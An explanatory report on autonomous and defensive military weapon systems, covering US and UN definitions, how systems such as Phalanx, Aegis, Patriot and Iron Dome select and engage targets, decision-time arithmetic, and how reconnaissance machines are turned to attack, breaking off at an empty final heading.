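# Defensive uses of autonomous military systems and the risk of unintended engagement

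## What is an autonomous military system, and what is an unintended engagement?

An autonomous military system is a machine that carries out part of a military task without a person directing each step. The term covers very different machines. A small reconnaissance drone flies a programmed route and sends video to a soldier. A warship's gun uses its own radar to find an incoming missile and fires on it while a sailor watches a screen. An expendable armed drone circles over a road, compares its camera images with stored images of military vehicles, and dives on a vehicle that matches. An error by the reconnaissance drone results in bad video, but an error by the armed drone can kill the people in the wrong vehicle.

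Navies call the gun a close-in weapon system, a short-range automatic gun or missile system that is a ship's or base's last defence against incoming weapons. The armed drone is a loitering munition, which waits over an area until it finds a target or is assigned one.

### The steps of an attack

Asking which parts of the job a machine does is more useful than asking whether the whole machine is autonomous. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take this point from earlier work by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz and apply it to a sequence that US officers use: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A slightly different division is clearer for air defence. Detecting means noticing that something is there, from a radar echo or a patch of heat. Tracking means joining successive detections into a running record of one object's position, speed and presumed identity,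 which operators call a track. A person or machine must then identify the object, select it as a target, engage it (use force against it, whether or not the shot hits) and assess the result.

| Step | Reconnaissance drone | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Loitering munition that picks its own vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Camera records, a person notices | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
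| Identify | Person | Machine, largely from speed and course | Machine, from shape or heat |
| Select | Person, for some other weapon | Machine | Machine, within an area and target type that a person set |
| Engage | No weapon | Machine, while an operator can stop it | Machine; an operator can stop it only if the radio link holds |
| Assess | Person | Machine | Person with another sensor, since the munition has blown up |

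The last two columns are nearly the same. The gun and the munition differ in where they look and what they look for. The gun fires at things that come towards its own ship, while the munition goes out to search. The table also leaves out some of what people do, such as switching the gun to automatic and choosing the sector it covers.

Which tasks a system performs autonomously matters as much as how much autonomy it has. Lundgren and Wood compare a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified with one that finds the target and leaves the tracking to a person. Each machine performs only one step, but the second concerns them much more.

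### Friend, foe or unknown

Identifying aircraft from a distance is hard. Radar shows an aircraft's position and movement but very little about whose it is. Armed forces therefore use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship or battery sends a coded radio query and a transponder on a friendly aircraft or ship sends back the correct coded reply. IFF can only confirm friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, but it may also be an airliner, which carries no military codes, or a friendly jet with a broken transponder or outdated settings.

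What a crew may do about a silent aircraft depends on the rules of engagement, a commander's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. Air defence units commonly work under one of three orders. "Weapons free" lets the crew fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at what it has identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Changing the order from "weapons free" to "weapons tight" therefore forbids the crew to fire at the silent aircraft, even though the radar and software are unchanged.

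A system or crew can class a harmless object as hostile (a false alarm) or a hostile object as harmless (a miss). "Miss" here does not mean a shot that fails to hit. The engagement threshold is the level of evidence of hostility at which a system or crew fires. Lowering it lets fewer attackers through but puts more harmless objects at risk. Better sensors or more time can reduce both kinds of mistake, which adjusting the threshold alone cannot do. A warship under missile attack in open ocean has good reason to set a lower threshold than the same ship in a peacetime strait with many airliners overhead.

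### From watching to attacking people

Reconnaissance is among the less dangerous uses. An error, such as logging a tractor as a rocket launcher, does no damage until someone acts on it, and another analyst may have hours to correct it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military software by task and gives Palantir's MetaConstellation as an example of reconnaissance. MetaConstellation merges data from satellites, radars and acoustic sensors and runs models that detect and track objects.

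When a system suggests targets, its errors are closer to the use of a weapon. Reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts have described Lavender, a database that ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat, using phone metadata, social-media links and changes of address. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any lethal or destructive action. That approval is the only chance to catch an error, so its value depends on how carefully the operator checks the suggestion. People who work with such systems are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Wood and colleagues add that an intelligence tool and a target-suggesting tool can make the same mistake, and that the difference is in what people then do with the output.

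When a system intercepts munitions, the machine fires. Its intended target is a missile, shell or drone with nobody aboard, so a correct engagement hurts no one directly, aside from falling debris. But people have only seconds to reconsider, and they cannot recall a burst of cannon fire. The harm from an error depends on what else in the sky the sensor could mistake for a munition. If it mistakes a crewed aircraft for one, the system can kill the people aboard.

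A system that attacks crewed vehicles is expected to kill people when it works correctly. If it makes an error, it may hit a friendly tank, an ambulance or a farm truck, and the operator can prevent this only before impact and with a working link. Vehicles have distinctive shapes and emissions, and Lundgren and Wood think that machines are generally more reliable at recognising them than at working out who is a combatant. There is little public evidence of how reliable they are. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose image-recognition software was trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that those frames would fill 3.7 hours of footage at 60 frames a second, or 9.25 hours at 24, and doubt that this is enough. Their calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because carefully chosen still images vary far more than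 consecutive frames of film. A more useful figure would be the software's error rate on vehicles and backgrounds that were not in its training set, which can't be determined from the size of that set.

Attacks on people are at the far end of the range. The law protects civilians, and also fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, so a machine would have to recognise a person's status and conduct as well as a human shape. A mistaken attack kills directly and cannot be undone.

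This scale leaves out how long a machine works alone. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Bayraktar Kizilelma, both uncrewed combat aircraft, are meant to carry out a range of tasks under a human pilot's command. Wood and colleagues expect the pilot's workload to grow with the number and sophistication of the aircraft, and faster fighting increases the temptation to treat the human as the bottleneck.

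### The American definitions

Most writers start from the definition in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may therefore not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone whose pilot picks the target and fires falls outside the definition, however advanced its flight software. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms at all, such as a drone that only films.

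A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The system may still find and track candidates, rank them, time the shot and home in on the target. The classification depends on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but "any tank of this model" does not. A missile that a crew sends against a tank column on a particular road is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches the district for tanks of that type is autonomous.

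Some homing missiles lock on only after launch. The department counts these as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The label therefore depends on how a weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself. This is also true of drones with the "last mile" modules that Ukrainian firms such as TAF Drones sell, which complete an attack after jamming has cut the radio link. Such a drone is semi-autonomous for that attack if the pilot chose the vehicle before the link was cut, but not if the software chose it afterwards.

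An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. This is supervised autonomy, and the ship's gun has it. Supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, since the machine still selects and fires by itself if the operator does nothing. The definition concerns design, and whether a real operator can react in time is a separate matter. (Some supervised defensive systems also escape the senior review that the directive otherwise requires.)

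### Force that nobody intended

The department defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This includes unacceptable collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians or their property beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, is one type of unintended engagement.

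The department attributes such engagements to "failure", which it defines as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. It lists human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and unanticipated situations on the battlefield as possible causes. It also lists enemy actions, including cyber-attack, tampering with the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and decoys. The list is explicitly incomplete. Several causes can combine in one accident, so any account of an accident has to distinguish what the machine did, such as showing a wrong identity on a screen, from what people did, such as deciding to fire.

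An unintended engagement can happen without a malfunction. For example, a missile battery may be working exactly as its builders specified when it fires on a friendly jet whose transponder has failed, because its software treats fast objects that send no transponder signal as hostile. Some malfunctions, such as a jammed gun, cause no engagement at all.

Not all harm to bystanders counts as an unintended engagement. The law allows a commander to strike an ammunition depot knowing that the blast may injure people in the street, provided the commander rightly judges that this harm is not excessive for the military advantage and takes feasible precautions. The department's test is somewhat stricter than the law, because the damage must also fit the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. Lawful harm can still be an unintended engagement if the orders forbade it. If a commander orders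 a drone to hit a bus full of civilians and it does, the strike is a war crime but not an unintended engagement.

Classification is harder when a crew fires at a track it believes is a bomber and the track turns out to be an airliner, because the crew did mean to hit that track. The engagement is still best read as unintended, since the crew meant to hit a bomber, not an airliner. Otherwise the term would exclude misidentification, which is much of what it is meant to cover.

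The department uses "minimising failure" to mean reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. It expressly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing, so it accepts some false alarms in order to avoid misses. The directive does not specify how many, and it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

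### The quarrel over the definition

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In 2025 they argued over the word "lethal". One draft tied the word to the capacity to cause death, while a later one said only that using a weapon without loss of life does not exclude it from the definition, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows the talks. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a definition, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). As quoted by Lundgren and Wood, it covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in, "in a way that results in loss of life". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the definition but complained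 that states including Russia and the United States had weakened the wider text, which lost its references to predictability and reliability. In November the convention's members gave their experts two more years to develop an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Lundgren and Wood, in a draft from the same month, think that both the UN and the US wording cover too much. A missile interceptor built to hit only objects can kill people when debris falls on a town, so it may count as lethal. They argue that "select and engage" covers landmines, radar-homing missiles, missile interceptors and, read literally, a combat dog or a chatbot that picks foreign civilians online and argues with them. A literal reading also excludes a broken weapon, because it cannot select anything while broken.

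Some of these examples are not problems for the American directive, because it excludes mines and cyberspace capabilities and its stated purpose is to deal with weapons that fail. But those exclusions are lost when other people use the definition without the scope clause. The main complaint, that the definition gives a ship's gun and a vehicle-hunting munition the same label, still applies.

Narrow definitions also have drawbacks. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood object that this builds unpredictability into the definition and makes every such weapon unlawful from the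 start. Their objection seems too strong, since any computer with memory changes its internal states, and Taddeo and Blanchard don't require a weapon to be able to rewrite its own rules.

Lundgren and Wood's solution is a broad base definition, supplemented by details of which functions are autonomous and to what degree, whether the target is a person or an object, and whether the weapon can move. They have no clear test for "defensive", because that depends on how a weapon is used, but they offer mobility as a rough guide, since a weapon fixed to a ship or a site will mostly defend it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing American terms. The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence. Under the old British wording, decades of accidents with automatic air defences would not count as evidence about autonomous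 weapons, because none of those systems would qualify as autonomous.

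## How does a defensive weapon select and fire at a target by itself?

Automatic air defence dates from the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the Mark 56, which used a radar and a computer to aim guns at aircraft. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that the equipment has improved since then but still works on the same principle. A radar measures an object's position and movement. A computer compares those measurements with limits that people have set, and the weapon can fire at any object whose measurements fall within them.

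SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. Horowitz (2015) reported that at least 30 had supervised autonomous defences against attacks too fast for people to respond to. The second figure is probably lower because many automatic systems wait for a person's approval before they fire.

### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a close-in weapon system that US Navy ships have carried since 1980. It has a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon and its own two radars, on a mount that sailors can bolt to almost any deck. NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, describes an engagement from start to finish.

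A sailor loads the gun, switches it on and sets it to automatic. The search radar picks up an approaching missile at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km), and the software starts a track and applies three tests:

1. Is the object getting closer? The software discards anything moving away.
2. Could the object hit the ship, given its heading and speed?
3. Does its speed lie between a set minimum and maximum? An operator can adjust both limits by hand.

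The software ranks the objects that pass and can process up to six at once. A second radar, which covers a smaller area more precisely, locks on to the most urgent one at about 5 miles. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles.

The second radar then tracks both the missile and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it, a method called closed-loop spotting. The gun keeps firing until the missile disappears from the radar, or until its speed and direction change so abruptly that it must be breaking up. Phalanx then turns to the next target or stops. Crews can also choose a setting in which the software goes through the same steps but only recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun.

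The second test is looser than some summaries suggest. According to SIPRI, Phalanx engages only objects whose predicted path ends at the ship. The NavWeaps article, which SIPRI cites, describes a test of whether the object could still *manoeuvre* to hit the ship. Under that description, an aircraft that would pass well astern can meet the test. This makes sense against missiles that weave, but it means more harmless traffic meets the test too.

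None of the three tests checks the target's identity. Phalanx does not recognise IFF signals, so a working transponder does not protect a friendly aircraft. A friendly jet that flies towards the ship within the speed limits looks like a target, and the crew is responsible for keeping such jets away or keeping the gun out of automatic mode while they are near. The tests also don't check whether anyone is aboard the target or what lies behind it in the line of fire. In 1991 a Phalanx in automatic mode fired at a cloud of radar decoys and hit the American battleship that had launched them.

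The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact sheet describes Phalanx as autonomously performing search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. "Evaluation" here means little more than the three tests. The current version, Block 1B, adds an infrared camera for use against small boats, helicopters and drones. An operator can use the camera to identify a target by eye. A land version called Centurion engages only incoming projectiles, and SIPRI attributes this restriction to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. Centurion's rounds destroy themselves in flight so that live ammunition doesn't fall on the people below.

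### Aegis and Patriot

Aegis links a warship's radars, computers and missiles, and can attack as well as defend. Its crew enters rules in advance. Each rule sets an action for objects that meet certain conditions, such as speed, height, course, distance and IFF (identification friend or foe) reply. The action may be to alert someone, prepare a shot or fire.

The modes differ in how much the computer may do under those rules. In manual operation, a person orders each engagement. In the intermediate modes, the computer works out the shot and a person authorises it. In full automatic, the ship fires at any track that satisfies the rules unless somebody stops it. SIPRI reports that the navy reserves full automatic for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The US Navy commander Montgomery (2019) explains in *Trust in the Machine* that crews normally set Aegis to require an operator's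 permission in peacetime. A key-operated switch can also disable the missile launchers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis beside Phalanx and Patriot among weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. Aegis can do this, but on most days the crew's settings prevent it. When the crew does switch to automatic, it has already judged what the system should engage. An officer who writes a rule to engage anything fast and low from the north is deciding in advance about every object that fits that description, including some nobody anticipated.

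Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile system against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies tracks by speed, height and path, and can send identification friend or foe (IFF) queries. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends engagements and an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot launches at tracks it has classed as threats unless the operator intervenes. According to SIPRI, the choice of mode depends on the threat and how imminent it is. The case for automatic mode is good against ballistic missiles, which leave little time and follow a path no airliner could fly, but much weaker against aircraft, which are slower and easier to confuse with one another. John Hawley, who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* that he has become less optimistic about the safety of such automation.

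### Iron Dome and Trophy

Israel's Iron Dome protects a wide area with many empty places, so it checks whether a rocket will land in one of them, which Phalanx does not do. Its radar tracks the rocket, and its computer predicts where the rocket will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the battery can save its interceptor. If it is heading for a town, the system prepares a launch, which an operator approves or, in the supervised mode, can abort.

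The system can predict where an unguided rocket will land because the rocket follows a simple curve once its motor burns out. The prediction is less reliable for a cruise missile or a drone, which can turn at any moment. Choosing what to intercept also depends on a map of what is worth protecting, which people have to draw and update.

Vehicle protection systems work at the shortest range. Trophy, an Israeli system, uses radar to detect a rocket or missile coming at a tank, checks the projectile's speed and course, and fires a countermeasure at it a short distance from the vehicle. SIPRI found that all 17 models in its survey carry out the whole sequence without a person. The crew can switch the system off but can't veto a particular shot.

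According to figures SIPRI takes from a report for the US Congress, a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. A person would be too slow at either distance. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers only 90 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the rest of the 400 metres presumably allows time for detection, tracking and the countermeasure's flight.

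Misidentification is a small risk here, since few harmless objects fly at a tank at that speed from that distance. The main danger is to people near the tank, because many of these systems fire explosive rounds that can kill infantry or passers-by even when the system has correctly identified the incoming rocket. SIPRI gave this as one reason the United States had not fielded such a system by 2017. The US Army has since fitted Trophy to some of its Abrams tanks. Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties during the 2014 campaign in Gaza, but SIPRI found little other information about the effects on bystanders.

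### The time budget

A ship's radar can't see past the curve of the Earth, so a missile that skims the waves appears late. The distance in kilometres at which the radar first has a clear line to the missile is about

4.12 × (√radar height + √target height),

with both heights in metres. The constant allows for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. A missile at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 850 metres per second it needs about 32.

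The defence can't use all of that time. Suppose the radar and computer need 5 seconds to form a reliable track, an operator needs 10 seconds to look at it and approve a launch, and the interceptor averages 700 metres per second. These round numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 92.1 s | 32.5 s |
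| Left after detection and tracking | 87.1 s | 27.5 s |
| Left after the operator's decision | 77.1 s | 17.5 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 23.1 s | 9.6 s |
| Left when the interceptor meets the missile | 54.0 s | 7.9 s |
| Missile's distance from the ship then | 16.2 km | 6.7 km |

If the first interceptor fails against the slower missile, the crew has time to check the result and try again, probably more than once. Against the faster missile, the crew has time for perhaps a hurried second shot before the close-in gun takes over. Removing the operator's 10 seconds leaves 12.4 seconds after the first interception instead of 7.9. The gain is only 4.5 seconds because the interceptor then flies further out to meet the missile.

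Automation makes much more difference against a salvo. Suppose four of the faster missiles arrive together and the operator considers them one at a time. The operator decides 15, 25, 35 and 45 seconds after the missiles cross the horizon, but the missiles hit at 32.5 seconds, so the last two decisions come too late. The operator could approve all four at once, but would then no longer examine each track. Software can process four tracks almost immediately, and the limit is then the number of interceptors the ship can launch and guide.

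Phalanx has even less time to respond. NavWeaps gives a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres for one of the gun's standard rounds. The slower missile crosses that distance in 5 seconds and the faster one in 1.8. Phalanx can process six threats, but it has only one gun, so it may not be able to stop two fast missiles arriving a second apart. These times support the description by NAVSEA, the US Navy command that buys and maintains ships, of close-in weapons as built for automated responses faster than human reaction times.

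The case for automatic fire is weaker when the radar is higher, because it can detect a missile from farther away. An aircraft at 3,000 metres can detect the same missile from about 235 km, which gives the ship more than four and a half minutes' warning even against the faster one, if the aircraft can pass on the track. A navy can gain some decision time with better sensors, though keeping an aircraft overhead day and night is expensive.

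Montgomery argues for more trust in automation and opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea. When the alarm sounds, the crew has less than 5 seconds to react to missiles flying at three times the speed of sound. The missiles sink the ship while its Aegis system is waiting for permission to fire. The story fairly illustrates how waiting for permission uses up time, but it assumes that automatic fire would have saved the ship.

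### Drones, cameras and automatic turrets

The pressure to automate defences against attack drones comes more from the number of drones, and from the cost of using large missiles against them, than from their speed. The propeller-driven Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities in large numbers, cruises at roughly 50 metres per second, so a gun that reaches 1 km has 20 seconds to deal with one. That is enough time for a person to check the target and approve firing, but if ten arrive together, the gun has 2 seconds for each.

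Slow drones also weaken the tests that Phalanx relies on. A minimum speed of 150 metres per second would exclude light aeroplanes and helicopters. To include a Shahed, the operator has to set the minimum below 50 metres per second, and many of those aircraft then pass the test too. Small quadcopters are slower still, and their speeds overlap with those of birds.

Makers of counter-drone weapons have therefore turned to cameras. Engineers train recognition software on labelled images to score how closely a new image resembles a target such as a Shahed drone, and the engagement threshold applies to that score. Unlike a speed test, the software can distinguish a drone from a bird or light aeroplane flying at the same speed. But it has no short list of limits that an officer can read and change, and its error rate may rise in fog, at odd angles or against backgrounds that were rare in training.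 A single camera measures distance poorly, so many systems also use a radar or laser to measure it. Both armies in Ukraine fly some of the same commercial quadcopters, so a drone's shape doesn't prove who owns it, and few small drones carry IFF.

Older sentry guns had similar limits. South Korea's Super aEgis II can detect a human-sized target with its cameras at a claimed 3 km by day, but SIPRI found that such guns rely mainly on heat and motion and can't distinguish civilians from soldiers. The maker designed the Super aEgis II to fire without a human operator, but prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The maker said that all its users had set the gun to require an operator's password and manual command.

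Ukraine's interceptor drones usually automate much less than Phalanx. A radar or a network of microphones detects the incoming drone, and a crew launches a small, fast interceptor towards it. The pilot of a Sting, made by the Ukrainian group Wild Hornets, steers by video until the target is in view. On some interceptors, software can then lock on to the target's image and steer the last stretch, until the interceptor rams the target or explodes beside it. Such an interceptor is still semi-autonomous if the pilot chose the target. Merops, an American interceptor, can navigate by itself when jamming cuts its link. Ukraine has used it, and NATO forces brought it to Poland and Romania in late 2025.

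Sky Sentinel, an automatic Ukrainian machine-gun turret made public in 2025, gets a target's position from radar, then tracks the target, calculates where to aim and fires. Its developers say that it needs almost no human help once it is running, and that a prototype has shot down several Shahed drones. If it fires without a person approving each target, it is an autonomous weapon system like Phalanx, and someone on the ground decides when to switch it on.

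American counter-drone weapons mostly leave the decision to fire to a person. With the US Army's Coyote interceptor, radar finds the drone, an operator orders the launch, and a seeker guides the interceptor to its target. The Bullfrog, a machine gun on a motorised mount made by the Texan firm Allen Control Systems, finds and tracks drones by camera. The company has said that the gun could fire by itself but that a person approves the shot. Most public information about the newer weapons comes from their makers, who report kills more readily than false-alarm rates.

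Phalanx, a gun mounted on a ship's deck, has carried out every step from search to firing without a person for more than four decades. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, holds that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though narrower functions such as automatic target recognition are in use in Ukraine. By CSIS's standard, a fully autonomous machine would receive a goal and work out its own route, target and method of attack. Phalanx does not need that degree of autonomy to shoot down a missile or to hit the wrong aircraft by mistake.

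### Why these weapons are widely accepted

*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that defensive guns have caused far less legal and ethical concern than other autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, said in 2020 that it did not regard Phalanx and Iron Dome as a problem. Its reasons, quoted in Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), were that such systems "operate within tight parameters in relatively controlled environments", that they target munitions rather than people, and that humans can override them.

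The point about munitions holds for Centurion and Trophy, and largely for Iron Dome. It is weaker for Phalanx, whose official list of targets includes aircraft, helicopters and small boats. It is wrong for Patriot and Aegis, which armed forces bought partly to shoot down crewed aircraft. The new anti-drone turrets are meant for uncrewed targets, but they have to distinguish them from slow aircraft that carry people.

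The limits on where and for how long these weapons can fire by themselves also vary. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) observes that autonomous targeting began mostly at sea and in the air, which are generally less complex than land. A ship's gun with a range of a couple of kilometres covers a small area, but Russia's S-400 reportedly engages targets up to 250 km away, and a circle of that radius is larger than Syria. SIPRI notes that operators generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into air defence systems to mark out zones where firing is safe, which helps only as long as the data are right. A ship's crew may need automatic mode for the few minutes of an attack, while turrets defending a city against nightly drone raids may be kept ready for months.

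Of these reasons, Bode and Watts most dispute the claim that an operator is at hand. They distinguish a system that needs a person's approval before it attacks from one that gives a person a limited time to veto. They argue that at machine speed the first becomes the second, because the operator has time only to accept or refuse. The 10 seconds in the supersonic example above allow little more than that, and a tank crew with Trophy can't even veto. All their detailed cases involve systems that had already shot down the wrong aircraft, so the cases can't show how often supervision works, but they do show that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee it will. The pilot-flown interceptor drone allows the best supervision, because its pilot watches the target through a camera and can turn away until the last seconds, unless jamming has cut the link.

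## How does a reconnaissance or defensive system come to be used for attack?

People tolerate automatic defences in large part because they are called "defensive", a word with three senses. It can describe what engineers designed a system to do, its current task, or the purpose of the war or operation it serves. The same system can be defensive in one sense but not in another.

The Corsair is a 24-foot (7.3-metre) uncrewed boat built by the Texan firm Saronic. Saronic advertises it for surveillance, reconnaissance and logistics, according to Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026). In June 2026, a Corsair picked up the two crew of an army helicopter that had come down near the Strait of Hormuz. An operator steered the boat remotely, according to AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*. In July, US Central Command sent three Corsairs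 on a one-way attack on a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. Central Command said it aimed to weaken Iran's ability to attack merchant ships.

The Corsair is designed mainly for surveillance and transport, though Anadolu's *US sea drones enter combat* lists one-way attack among the missions its modular layout supports. It was used for a rescue in June and then for an attack in July. Washington said the July strike was meant to protect shipping, but Iran had obvious reasons to see it differently. How much the boats did on their own is not public. The target was a maintenance facility, which does not move, so planners could have chosen it in advance. If they did, the boats were at most semi-autonomous on that mission.

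The risk of hitting the wrong thing depends more on a system's task than on its design or purpose, because the task determines what the machine looks for and what else is nearby. A country resisting an invasion is still attacking when it sends a munition to hunt trucks, and having a just cause does not make the munition better at recognizing its targets. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that the system alone rarely determines whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use matter far more.

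### Arming a reconnaissance machine

The most direct way to turn a reconnaissance system into an attack system is to attach a weapon. The US Air Force flew the Predator as an unarmed reconnaissance drone in the 1990s. It test-fired Hellfire missiles from the drone in early 2001 and was using it to attack people in Afghanistan by the end of that year. The air force later changed the drone's designation from RQ-1 to MQ-1, where R stands for reconnaissance and M for multi-role.

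Small camera drones have also been turned into weapons, at a tiny fraction of the price. A soldier hangs a grenade from a release catch on a hobby quadcopter, flies it over a trench and drops the grenade while watching through the same camera that found the trench. Other crews strap explosives to the drone and fly it into the target. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says that drones on both sides now sometimes use software to complete the last seconds of an attack on their own.

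A pilot selects the target for both the Predator and the grenade-dropping quadcopter, so neither is an autonomous weapon system. But arming a drone removes a delay between seeing a target and striking it. A pilot who mistakes a farmer's shovel for a rifle can fire immediately if the drone is armed. If it is unarmed, the pilot has to ask someone else to fire, often an artillery unit, which can question the request.

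The US Navy is now arming its Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the navy first used it in live fire in July 2026, during an exercise off Hawaii in which two retired warships were sunk.

An unarmed, uncrewed boat can also injure people. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing one out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a navy test. The uncrewed boat's engine started, and the boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water, and the captain declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer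 when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had caused it.

*US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters report in TRT World, adds that BlackSea made the boat. It also describes another accident a few weeks later, when one drone boat stalled during a test and a second hit its side and vaulted over its deck. An unnamed person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

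*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes the towing accident as a "rogue drone" escaping human control for three minutes. The navy's statement does not include the three-minute figure, and its account fits a boat that carried out a command nobody had meant to send. The accident was not an engagement, since nobody used force against a target. But a Corsair can carry nearly 1,000 pounds (450 kg), and an accidental command to a boat loaded with explosives could do much more damage.

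### Passing a detection to a weapon

An unarmed reconnaissance machine can become part of an attack if its detections go to a unit that fires. Palantir's MetaConstellation, the data-merging software described earlier, can reportedly alert its users when conditions they have set are met. An alert that a launcher-sized vehicle has stopped near a bridge may prompt an analyst to look at more pictures. Without changing the detection software, staff can also send the same alert to a queue of proposed targets, so that a rule written to direct attention is used to suggest what to destroy.

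The same is true of face recognition. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, claims to have 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, and has offered its software to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues call its overall reliability unclear. A false match may distress a family if officials use the software to identify a dead soldier, but it could kill someone if an army used the software to identify targets.

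Suppose recognition software labels a tractor a rocket launcher, with a match score of only 0.7. The mapping program omits the score and displays a red symbol, which a targeting officer sees beside a picture captioned "launcher". The officer could compare the picture with one from another sensor, check last week's image of the same field, or telephone a nearby unit, but each of these takes time. An officer with only seconds to decide has just the picture that the software misclassified, and the wrong caption and automation bias both make the officer more likely to agree with the software. If the officer agrees, the artillery crew or pilot receives the coordinates with no indication that the identification was uncertain.

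The amount of checking can matter as much as the quality of the software. In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets, and 50 of them are harmless objects. Reviewers who catch 90% of these errors would let 5 through, but if they were so rushed that they caught only 30%, they would let 35 through, a sevenfold increase in mistaken strikes with no change in the software.

Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran in early 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* credits AI-assisted systems with helping to achieve that pace. Staff work in parallel and prepare many targets beforehand, so each target may have received more than 86 seconds of thought. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had about 29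 minutes for each. Hehir cites a reported American aim of 1,000 strikes in one hour, which would leave the same twenty teams 72 seconds per target unless they had done most of the checking in advance.

Hehir cites the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 children and teachers, as an example of acting too fast on faulty intelligence. She acknowledges that the blame has fallen mainly on human error, and she gives no evidence that software proposed the school as a target. The case is therefore better evidence about hurried decisions than about algorithms. Investigators may not always be able to separate the role of human haste from that of an algorithm. According to Hehir, when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US department responsible said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

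### Changing the list of targets

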